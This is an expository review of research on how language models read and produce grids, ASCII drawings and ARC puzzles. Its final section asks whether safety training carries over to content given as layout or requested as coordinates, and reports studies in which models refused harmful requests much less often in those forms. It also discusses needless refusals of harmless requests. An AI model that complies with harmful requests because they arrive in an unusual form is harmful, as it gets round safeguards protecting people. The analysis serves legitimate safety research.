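In another task, closer to recognition, the model received a list of coloured blocks and had to name the shape they formed, such as a row, a column or a cube. Gemini scored 87.5 out of 100, with partial credit for similar shapes, and GPT-4o scored 52.9. Sidhu and Hockenmaier conclude that the latest frontier models can solve their tasks, though harder variants may still be beyond them. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples per task, which raised its shape score from 22.7 to 93.4, above Gemini's. Since a small model can reach a high score by training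 on one kind of question, the score alone is not evidence of general spatial understanding.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep a grid up to date as it changes. A model received the contents of a grid of about 256 cells as a list of coordinates and values, followed by rules and a series of events, such as reflecting a rectangle, enlarging a connected region by one layer, or moving an object until something blocks it. The model then had to give the complete final grid, with every cell correct, in one reply and without tools.

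All six models copied the grid almost perfectly when there were no events. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the exact final grid in 95 per cent of cases after one event, 45 per cent after 16 and 13 per cent after 64. This looks like a collapse, but a small, steady error rate is enough to produce it. If each event carried an independent 5 per cent risk of a lasting error, the expected accuracy would be

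```
after 16 events:  0.95^16 = 0.44     (observed: 0.45)
after 64 events:  0.95^64 = 0.04     (observed: 0.13)
```

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did no worse on long histories than its single-event errors would predict. The figure at 64 events may be higher because later events overwrite some mistakes and some operations are much easier than others. Over histories of 8 to 64 events, the model was right in 79 of 96 cases when events gave a connected region a new value, but in only 17 of 96 when they enlarged or eroded one.

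Exact matching also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect grids had at most five wrong cells. After 64 events, the model got 81.6 per cent of cells right on average, while copying the initial grid would have got 51 per cent right. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact scores after eight events, but on the questions that both got wrong, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi and 67 for MiniMax.

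After many events, GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate on grids with more dimensions, even though the grids were nearly the same size. After one event, it gave about 61 exact answers out of 64 whether the grid had two, three or four dimensions. After 16 events, it gave 49 in two dimensions, 21 in three and 17 in four. The benchmark allowed up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which probably left room to rewrite a two-dimensional grid after each event. The model could therefore have reached a correct answer either by using an internal map or by carefully tracking the changes in text.

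### Where frontier models stand on ARC

The ARC puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 require a solver to recognize a rule and apply it exactly to the cells of a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games on grids of up to 64×64 cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The table gives percentage scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for late 2026.

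| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.4 |

The best models score close to the maximum on all three tests. An ARC grid is an array of numbers, each standing for a colour, and a tester can give it to a model as text or as a picture. The table does not record which form each model received, so it is not direct evidence of how well models read grids from text.

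Leaked puzzles could inflate such scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of this risk for the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which testers have already sent to commercial models. But high scores are possible without leakage. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition system solved 91.25 per cent of a private set, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. The winning systems can run offline, though their makers built them for this contest.

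Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to interpret. R&D World reported that every frontier model tested at its launch scored below 1 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8 per cent on the games but solves most of the static puzzles, so it can evidently read at least the smaller grids. The test set-up also has a large effect on scores, and much of the apparent failure to understand the games was evidently due to models not remembering earlier play. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to retaining the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent when the model carried forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with a set-up similar to OpenAI's.

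### Giving an agent cells or objects

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception, not planning, holds agents back on ARC-AGI-3. The November study compared nine ways of presenting the opening scenes of two games, using an answer key with seven points per scene, including which object the player controls, the goal and how to win. A text listing every cell, along with colours and connected regions, scored 3 of 28 points and used about 3,500 tokens. A briefing that stated objects and relations, such as "reachable in 6 steps", scored 25 points with about 370 tokens.

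These totals partly measure how much of the answer each presentation already contained. The better briefing included a labelled map and guessed each object's role, while the flat listing was text only and named no player or goal. Banwait also knew which presentation was which when grading them. Among intermediate versions, a redrawn map scored 8 points, a version with computed relations 15, and one with guessed roles 20. Stating relations therefore helped, but guesses about roles contributed at least as much. On other games, those guesses were often wrong, and they identified the player's object in only 6 of 14 keyboard-controlled games.

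In a separate trial, Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on one game. Given the board as a 64×64 array of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls and never reached the goal. Given a picture of the same board, it needed 12 to 24 actions, close to the human figure of about 10. Banwait ran each condition only once, and Gemini has trained on images, but the difference is consistent with the difficulty of finding vertical neighbours in a long sequence.

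The difference was much smaller over the full set of 25 public games. Banwait's agent, which used an open Qwen model, scored 59.4 per cent without the briefing and map and 63.5 per cent with them, though some other settings also differed between the two runs. In both runs the agent could write Python code to analyse the grid, so even without the briefing it could compute relations that the briefing would have supplied.

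GPT-6 Astra works in a similar way. Its notes record objects and coordinates in a compact shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own programs to parse the board and search for routes. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in the more favourable set-up. But a game lasts many turns, and the model can still work things out through its actions. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model perceives a grid all at once or converts it step by step into a list of coordinates.

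## Tests that ask models to produce a layout

In most reading benchmarks, a model answers a question about a finished layout. In a drawing test, it must produce the rows and columns itself from a description or only the name of a subject. Drawing needs separate tests because a model may represent a layout internally but fail to draw it, or draw it correctly without such a representation.

In an informal test, the blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked models whether a place was land or water, one pair of coordinates at a time, and plotted the answers as a map. Where a model's probabilities were available, the author plotted how probable "Land" was relative to "Water", as Willison (2025) explains in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* Many of the maps clearly showed New Zealand as a separate landmass. But a reader who asked models to draw the whole map in one conversation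 reported "fairly messy results" in the comments on the post. The models evidently contained more information about the map than they could draw, although each answer concerned only one place and the author arranged the answers into a map.

The opposite case, a correct drawing without a layout, can arise when the prompt already contains every position:

```
prompt:  a red circle, centre at row 12, column 12, radius 10 cells
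code:    canvas.circle(12, 12, 10, "red")
```

To write this code, a model only has to copy three numbers into the right places.

### Transcribing a picture and composing one

Nedungadi and colleagues separated these abilities in AM-Bench, a benchmark they published in August 2026. Eight models trained only on text and code wrote programs for a 24-by-24-cell canvas. The researchers invented six drawing commands so that models could not simply reproduce code they had seen in training.

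In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape but not what the picture showed, so the model could not fall back on a familiar drawing. The score compares each shape Rᵢ in the reference picture with Gᵢ, the area that the model drew for it:

```
score = (1/n) Σᵢ area(Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ) / area(Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ)
```

A perfect copy scores 1, and randomly placed shapes scored 0.072 on average. Every model had a median score of 1.0.

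The 145 reference pictures came from drawings that models had already managed, which could have made the task too easy. The researchers therefore built 100 harder pictures with up to 16 shapes and gave them to two Qwen models, which scored at least as well as before. They did worse only on icons with hollow outlines, because the instructions described only filled shapes.

In the layout task, the prompt named a subject and at most roughly described its appearance, such as a traffic light with three stacked circles. Each model drew each of 150 subjects 11 times, and two models that can read images scored the pictures out of 5. The table gives the mean translation score, the mean layout scores and the change in the layout score when models wrote SVG instead.

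| Model | Translation | Layout, judge 1 | Layout, judge 2 | Change with SVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | 4.33 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | 4.17 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | 4.13 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | 3.83 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | 3.74 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | 3.32 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | 3.12 | +0.51 |
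| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | 2.87 | +0.76 |

CodeLlama 34B transcribed pictures almost as accurately as GLM-4 32B but scored about half as high for composing them, so coding ability does not explain the difference in composition scores. Depending on the type of subject, 12 to 27 per cent of CodeLlama's drawings were almost entirely one colour.

The judges ranked the eight models in the same order but often disagreed about individual pictures. Two people compared 350 pairs of pictures and agreed on 70.6 per cent of them. In 74 pairs, both people preferred the same picture and judge 1 had given the two pictures different scores. Judge 1 had scored the preferred picture higher in 61 of those pairs. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores.

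A low layout score also does not necessarily mean that the model arranged the parts badly. Judge 1 gave nearly the same average marks for spatial accuracy (2.76) as for shape accuracy and completeness (both 2.72), so the total does not measure arrangement alone. Scenes with several elements (2.69) scored slightly higher than single familiar objects (2.45). The researchers think the canvas was too coarse for the details that make an object recognizable.

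Using SVG raised the average score by 0.37, and the weakest models gained the most, so roughly a third of the gap between GLM-4 32B and CodeLlama 34B depended on the drawing language. SVG was more familiar than the canvas commands and offered ellipses, curved paths and repeating patterns that they lacked.

### A coarse plan before the first shape

Nedungadi and colleagues tested whether the models represented a layout before writing any code. They divided the canvas into a 6 by 6 grid and calculated how often a model drew in each cell over its repeated attempts at a prompt. They then trained linear probes to predict these 36 frequencies from the model's activations on the prompt alone. They used frequencies rather than a single drawing as the target because a vague prompt allows many valid pictures.

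For all eight models, the probes achieved a higher R² than word statistics from the prompt, by 0.130 to 0.205 (mean 0.164). When the researchers shuffled which activations belonged to which prompt, R² fell to about zero.

This plan might be the model's own or simply what the prompt suggests to any model. For GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers therefore split the target into two parts:

```
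model's own layout = shared part + specific part
```

The shared part is the average layout of the other seven models for the same prompt, and the specific part is what remains. The table gives R² for each part. The ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score, based on how well one half of a model's drawings predicts the other half.

| Model | Target | Word statistics | Activations | Ceiling |
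|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | Own layout | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.955 |
| GLM-4 32B | Shared part | 0.289 | 0.550 | – |
| GLM-4 32B | Specific part | −0.014 | 0.005 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Own layout | 0.085 | 0.306 | 0.978 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Shared part | 0.293 | 0.573 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | Specific part | −0.029 | −0.005 | 0.941 |

The probes predicted the part of the layout that models share fairly well, but they could not predict the part specific to each model at all. The high noise ceilings show that each model departs from the others in much the same way every time it draws, so noise does not explain this failure. If a model is drawing a house on a hill, for example, a probe might predict from its activations that something belongs in the lower half of the canvas, but not that this model usually puts the house on the left.

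Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that a model determines the details as it draws. The result is consistent with this but does not establish it, because the details could already be present in a form that a linear probe misses, especially a probe trained on only 145 prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the shared plan is spatial. Activations could predict layouts better than word statistics simply because they encode what the words in a prompt mean, not just which words appear. In a separate comparison, each model's activations predicted the other models' layouts about as well as its own, as one would expect if the probes mainly recovered the prompt's meaning.

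### Moving a shape in an unfinished program

The researchers also tested how GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B respond to a change in the picture. They cut off a model's program after the first drawing command and added back the model's next command, either unchanged or with different coordinates. The model continued from there nine times for each version. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had inserted a new rectangle, and the models kept repeating it in 17 to 73 per cent of the continuations. Changing only the digits of the model's own command avoided this.

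The clearest results come from pictures that were complete once the added command was in place. GLM-4 32B drew something more in 43.8 per cent of continuations when the command was unchanged, and in 84.6 per cent when the shape was moved to a place that was empty in the original picture. For Gemma 2 27B, the rate rose from 2.5 to 41.2 per cent. Smaller moves, typically of 4 cells instead of 9, raised the rates by only 8 and 16 percentage points.

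These models therefore respond to where the shapes are, and more strongly when a shape is further from its original place. They do not stop drawing merely because they have written the usual number of commands.

It is harder to tell whether they were following a plan. According to the researchers, a model with a fixed plan should treat the moved shape as an error and correct it, while a model without one should carry on as usual. Drawing more looks like correction, but only Gemma tended to redraw where the shape had been. Among completed pictures, GLM tended to do the opposite. A model without a plan might also keep drawing because a picture with a displaced part looks unfinished.

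The edit changed the program text and not the activations, so it also does not show that the model uses the layout the probes decoded when it draws.

### Reading a grid and building one

In AM-Bench, a program turns coordinates into a picture. A model that draws in characters has to put every character in place itself. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (April 2026) tested this with Text2Space, a dataset of descriptions of up to eight objects with matching grids. For example, a description might place B diagonally below A on the right, D immediately right of B, and C directly under B. The grid is then:

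```
+--+--+--+
|A |  |  |
+--+--+--+
|  |B |D |
+--+--+--+
|  |C |  |
+--+--+--+
```

The model writes from left to right and from top to bottom, and it can't go back. It has to allow for three columns before it finishes the first line, although only D, on a later line, uses the third. If the description also put an object to the left of A, A could not be in the first column. A reader doesn't have this problem because the whole grid is already there.

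The study compared how often models built a correct grid from a description with how often they correctly described a given grid. It also tested the models on where one object was relative to another, giving them the description alone, the description plus a grid they had drawn first, or the description plus a correct grid.

| Model | Builds grid | Describes grid | Answers from description | Answers after drawing | Answers with correct grid |
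|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 58.1 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.0 | 59.7 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 |

Every model scored 13 to 27 percentage points higher at describing grids than at building them. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a grid has to satisfy every relation in the description, while a description only has to be correct about the relations it includes.

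The models' answers to questions are clearer evidence that building the layout is their weak point. Every model answered more accurately when given a correct grid, but less accurately when it drew a grid first, because the drawings were so often wrong. A correct grid also helped people, whose accuracy rose from 86.6 to 98.1 per cent in a trial with 11 participants.

GPT-4.1 answered 85.8 per cent of the questions from the description but built only 53.6 per cent of the grids correctly. Each question concerns a single pair of objects, and in about half the questions the description states their relation outright, so a model can answer these without working out the rest of the layout. The higher score on the questions therefore does not show that GPT-4.1 often worked out a layout that it could not draw.

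### When drawing seems easier than reading

Other tests found the opposite gap, with models drawing better than they recognized drawings. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an older model to write code that draws objects and scenes. The drawings were often recognizable. The researchers then turned people's sketches into code and asked the models what the code depicted. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4 recognized 23.4 per cent of the objects and 21.2 per cent of the scenes, while GPT-3.5 recognized 38.0 per cent of the scenes.

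In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) found a similar pattern in much newer models. A model listed up to eight colours, then wrote a square grid of numbers, each giving the colour of one pixel. The researchers asked for drawings of 100 common subjects at three grid sizes, and a separate image model matched each drawing to one of 500 names. In the reading task, the model received only the colours and numbers and chose the picture's name from ten options.

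| Model | Own drawings matched to the right name (%) | Pictures named from numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.7 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.0 | 21.8 |
| Seed-2.1 Pro | 72.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.0 | 12.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro could draw about half the subjects recognizably but named pictures barely better than chance. However, a model drawing a mushroom can choose a simple, standard one, whereas the naming task used shrunken photographs. All seven models named more pictures correctly when GPT-6 Astra, rather than an algorithm, had made the small versions.

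The results may conflict because the tasks give the model different amounts of freedom. In Text2Space, a drawing must satisfy every stated relation, so one misplaced object makes it wrong. In the other two studies, any recognizable version is good enough, so the model can produce one it is able to draw. A drawing score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles rows and columns unless the task fixes where things must go.

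Larger grids are harder for some models. Gemini 3.6 Flash's matching rate fell from 87 per cent on 16 by 16 grids to 72 per cent on 64 by 64, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The models almost always wrote the right number of rows and columns, so miscounting the row length cannot explain the decline.

Zhang and colleagues saw that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes filled a 64 by 64 grid with blocks about eight pixels wide, as if it were drawing on an 8 by 8 grid. Gemini drew a star without its five points. Large blocks may be easier to write because neighbouring rows are identical, so the model can copy the row above.

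### Drawings with many connections

Nikitin and Kravchenko (2026), in *PlanarBench*, gave models very little freedom. The model receives a list of connections between lettered points and has to draw them in characters without any lines crossing. For the connections A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D, one solution is:

```
A---B
|   |
C---D
```

The vertical bar below B connects B to D only if it is in the same column as both, so the drawing depends on alignment across lines. The benchmark has 199 such networks with two to seven points. The researchers tested 91 models and settings, all released by December 2025, giving each one attempt per network. GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, with 159.5 out of 199. The most common error was a missing connection between correctly placed points, and some lines were broken because one character was slightly out of place.

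Scores correlated much more strongly with the number of connections (r = −0.85) than with the number of points (r = −0.47), and hardly at all with the size of the drawing. Nikitin and Kravchenko suggest that models struggle to satisfy many relations at once. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that every connection is another chance to make a mistake. If each connection succeeded independently with probability p, a drawing with m connections would succeed with probability p^m.

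As a rough check, their results give an average score of 92.0 per cent for the one network with a single connection, so p would be about 0.92.

| Connections | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 92.0 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 46.4 | 27.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.92^m (%) | 92.0 | 84.6 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 55.8 | 47.2 |

The scores start close to the prediction and then fall far below it. Averaging over strong and weak models should make them fall more slowly, so each connection seems to become harder as the number of connections grows. The comparison is approximate because some drawings received half marks. Some of the extra difficulty comes from the characters, since slashes, bars and dashes allow only a few angles. For example, four points that are all connected to each other are easy to draw on paper but awkward in text.

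Written reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 39.5 to 95.5 and Kimi K2's from 25 to 78. These gains would be expected if the main problem is having to choose positions too early, because a model that reasons first can work out the coordinates before it writes the first line. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, however, made no difference.

### Training models to draw

If building the layout is the weak point, practice at building might also improve performance on other spatial tasks. Text2Space trained copies of Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples. One copy learned to build grids from descriptions, one learned to describe grids, and one learned both. The training included no question answering. The study then tested the copies on questions about descriptions, without any drawing, and on three outside benchmarks that contain no grids: StepGame (chains of directions), bAbI task 19 (routes between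 places) and SpartQA (scenes described in more complex language). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Builds grid | Describes grid | Answers from description | StepGame | bAbI 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 54.9 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Building | 67.9 | 53.5 | 82.2 | 64.8 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| Describing | 24.1 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 48.8 | 28.5 | 70.7 |
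| Both | 64.6 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 63.3 | 38.4 | 75.5 |

Learning to build grids improved the answers by 7.2 percentage points and raised the scores on all three outside benchmarks. The paper concludes that building is necessary for these gains. The best support comes from StepGame, where building raised the score by 9.9 points and describing lowered it by 6.1.

The largest gain, more than 40 points on SpartQA, is the least convincing because learning to describe grids helped slightly more there than learning to build them, so building cannot be what mattered. Since the training was so brief and the untrained model had no worked examples, part of the gain may reflect a better understanding of how to answer.

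The two kinds of training also differ in that learning to build grids gives a model practice at reading spatial descriptions, which the later questions require, while learning to describe grids gives it practice at writing them. Training a model to turn the same descriptions into a non-visual output, such as a list of coordinates, would show whether the grid itself matters.

Drawing practice has also helped models that take images as input. Zhang and colleagues trained some copies of Molmo2-4B on 500,000 ordinary examples, and others on the same examples plus 2,000 in which the model rebuilt an image as a grid of numbers. The copies given the extra examples averaged 54.6 per cent on 16 image benchmarks, compared with 54.1 per cent for the others, and scored higher in three of four pairs of training runs. Qwen3-VL models improved by 1.6 to 3.7 points when similar examples were added, although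 they also trained for slightly longer.

Neither study examined the trained models' activations, so it is not known whether practice at drawing gives a model a clearer internal layout or only improves its answers to spatial questions.

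## Whether safety training carries over to meaning held in layout

Safety training may not carry over to content that a model reads from a table or a character drawing, even if it covers the same content in prose. Models learn to read layout during pretraining, as a by-product of predicting text. Safety training comes afterwards, and its examples are mostly ordinary prose. A refusal learned from those examples occurs only if the meaning recovered from the layout reaches the internal representations that trigger refusal, and nothing in the training ensures that it does.

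Researchers have reported such failures, but no benign or defensive study appears to have measured refusal on text layout itself. The case for and against the argument therefore relies on analogies, mainly with models that were given a new output form, wording or task after their safety training.

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that text-only models learn to read common layout formats without being specifically taught. They count characters towards a line break and find cells in tables. The evidence is weaker for pictures, since even the best model on ASCIIEval recognized fewer than half of the drawings when given them as text. Some developers may also deliberately train models on tables and grids, but safety training could just as easily fail to cover an ability taught this way.

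The claim about safety examples is plausible but hard to check, because commercial developers disclose little about their safety data, which may include tables or drawings. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, write that safety training and evaluation happen almost entirely in chat and virtual environments. Public datasets fit this description. For example, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models on harmful requests from BeaverTails, Do-Not-Answer and SorryBench, all collections of written instructions.

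The remaining premise is that recovered meaning has to reach the model's representations of harmfulness and refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these representations in models given ordinary instructions, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, reflected whether the model would refuse. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

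The researchers tested whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately by asking them whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Their summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which the researchers take to mean that the model's judgment had not changed. This result is ambiguous, because a direction that promotes words of refusal would favour "No" whatever the model's judgment. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, since a direction that merely promoted refusal would not produce it.

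Safety training could fail to carry over to layout in two ways. The model might recover a drawing's meaning without representing it as harmful, or represent the harm without refusing. The depth at which the meaning becomes available could also matter. In Martorell's navigation study, probe accuracy for position peaked later in the network for drawn grids than for coordinates. If the components that assess harm operate mostly before a drawing's meaning is available, they could miss it, but nobody has tested this.

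### Four cases

Whether a model can read a layout and whether its safety behaviour responds are separate matters, which gives four cases for a harmful request:

| | Safety behaviour responds | Safety behaviour does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can read the layout** | It refuses because of the content | It understands the request and complies: a blind spot |
| **Model cannot read the layout** | It refuses without knowing the content | It misunderstands the request and gives a useless or unrelated reply |

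A model has a blind spot only when it reads the layout correctly but shows no safety response. A model that cannot read the layout and does not refuse may look safe, but only because it lacks an ability that a later model may have.

A model might also learn to treat any unusual block of characters as suspicious, and then decline to help with a harmless diagram without reading it. The content of safety examples affects how often models refuse needlessly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both together. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests, and this held for safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

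A refusal rate alone cannot distinguish the cases. Let r be the share of harmful layouts that a model can read, q the share of those that it refuses, and s the share of unreadable ones that it refuses. Then

```
refusal rate = rq + (1 − r)s
blind spot   = r(1 − q)
```

A model with r = 0.4, q = 1 and s = 0 refuses 40 per cent of the requests and has no blind spot. A model with r = 0.8, q = 0.5 and s = 0 also refuses 40 per cent, but it understands and answers another 40 per cent. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to measure reading separately, preferably on harmless material of the same difficulty.

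The formula also implies that better reading could widen or shrink the blind spot, depending on how q changes. If r rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while q stays at 0.5, the blind spot grows from 20 to 40 per cent. If q also rises to 0.9, the blind spot shrinks to 8 per cent. When r doubles, the blind spot shrinks only if the share of readable requests that the model fails to refuse falls by more than half.

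There is some reason to expect q to rise with r, because a model that reads a layout well may represent its meaning much as it represents the same meaning in prose, so that refusals learned from prose apply. Vision-language models, which add an image component to a language model, offer an analogy. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured how far apart image and text representations were in five such models. Models with a larger distance tended to give unsafe replies more often (a correlation of 0.71), but with only five models, this could easily arise by chance.

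Their training experiment is stronger evidence. While the image component learned to support captions, they added a penalty for distance from the text:

```
total loss = caption loss + α × average squared distance
             between image and text vectors
```

Making images produce vectors similar to those of text lowered the rate of unsafe replies by up to 16.3 per cent in one model family, without any safety examples. Refusals that the language model had learned from text evidently then applied to images more often. Character drawings, unlike images, enter the model as ordinary text tokens. If the model represents their meaning far from that of the corresponding prose, the distance must arise deeper in the network, where nobody has measured it.

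### Safety training in one output form

The most relevant training study changed the form of the answer rather than the input. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. The requests in each pair shared an image and a question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location, as the coordinates of a point or box. The requests covered direct harm, social bias and physical danger from robots.

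All five models refused less often when they had to answer in coordinates instead of words. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9 to 19.4 per cent for direct harm, from 75.9 to 16.7 for bias and from 43.8 to 12.7 for physical danger. The models may have refused less because a set of coordinates leaves no room for a refusal, so the researchers told four of them to refuse harmful requests and gave them placeholder coordinates to use when refusing. Refusal remained lower for coordinates than for words in every model and category.

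They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests it refused in each form, and the percentage of harmless requests it refused on a separate benchmark.

| Safety examples | Coordinates: harm / bias / danger | Words: harm / bias / danger | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 | 15.3 |
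| Answers in words only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Coordinates only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9 | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9 | 24.7 |

After safety training on requests written in words, the model refused such requests more often in two of the three categories, but it refused requests given as coordinates less often than before training in all three. Training with coordinates raised refusal of both kinds of request. The training data did not cover physical danger, so what the model learned carried over to a new subject but not from words to coordinates.

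The comparison is weakened by unequal training data, since the version trained only in words had 20 refusal examples and the version trained only on coordinates had 100. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise refusal in words. Quantity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but many more examples in words might still have worked.

The drop below the original level may have come from the 1,548 ordinary location tasks in the training mixture, which were added to preserve the model's skill. The mixture had no refusals in the same form, so these tasks may have taught the model to always answer a request for coordinates with coordinates. If so, training a model to read or draw grids could weaken its refusals in grid tasks unless the training also included safety examples in grid form. In related work, *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning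 on a superficial style of text increases safety risks, and it proposes adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

Shayegani and colleagues also examined the activations at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these over harmless text prompts (μ₀) and over harmful ones (μ₁), and located each new request h on the line between the two averages:

```
position = (h − μ₀)·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²
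```

A position of 0 is the average for harmless requests, and 1 is the average for harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, harmful requests that asked for coordinates lay near 0, while the same requests asking for words extended further towards 1. Fine-tuning moved both kinds of harmful request towards 1 and left harmless requests near 0.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether it judges the request harmful. A position near 0 may therefore mean only that the model was about to comply, not that it had failed to detect the harm. Results from VisionReasoner-7B, which reasons in writing before it answers, support this reading. Its written reasoning favoured refusal on 64.5 per cent of the bias requests, yet it gave a location for more than 99 per cent of them.

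The gap also appears in physical tasks. Sun and colleagues found that models refused 73 per cent of text requests, but between 18 and 25 per cent when the same models controlled a simulated robot.

The analogy with layout is imperfect because the harmful question in these studies was in plain language, so the models did not have to reconstruct it from rows and columns. The results show that refusal can depend on the form of a task even when the question is easy to read, but they do not measure how often a model that reads a harmful layout would fail to refuse.

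### Why safe behaviour may generalize worse than ability

Better training may not be enough to remove such gaps. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the problem lies in safety itself, because the relationship between a task and how to do it safely can be more complicated than the relationship between a task and how to do it at all.

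They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A controller steers a system whose state x changes according to

```
next x = Ax + Bu + Dw
```

where u is the controller's action and w a disturbance. Each task is a matrix Q that specifies which states are costly. The best controller is a function K(Q) of the task, and the safe version must also perform well under the worst disturbance. The researchers measure how sharply K changes between similar tasks by its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in K to the change in Q. The higher this constant, the harder it generally is to infer K for a new task from known examples. Under certain conditions, they show that

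```
Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)
```

Here R sets the penalty on actions, double bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number up to 1 that depends on how the matrices fit together. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), which is about 17 when ‖A‖ is 0.01 but only 0.67 when ‖A‖ is 0.25. The theorem therefore does not always show that safety is harder. In numerical tests, however, the safe controller consistently had the higher constant, even where the theorem's conditions did not hold.

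The experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table gives the average distance between agent and teacher, on a different scale in each setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated drone | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
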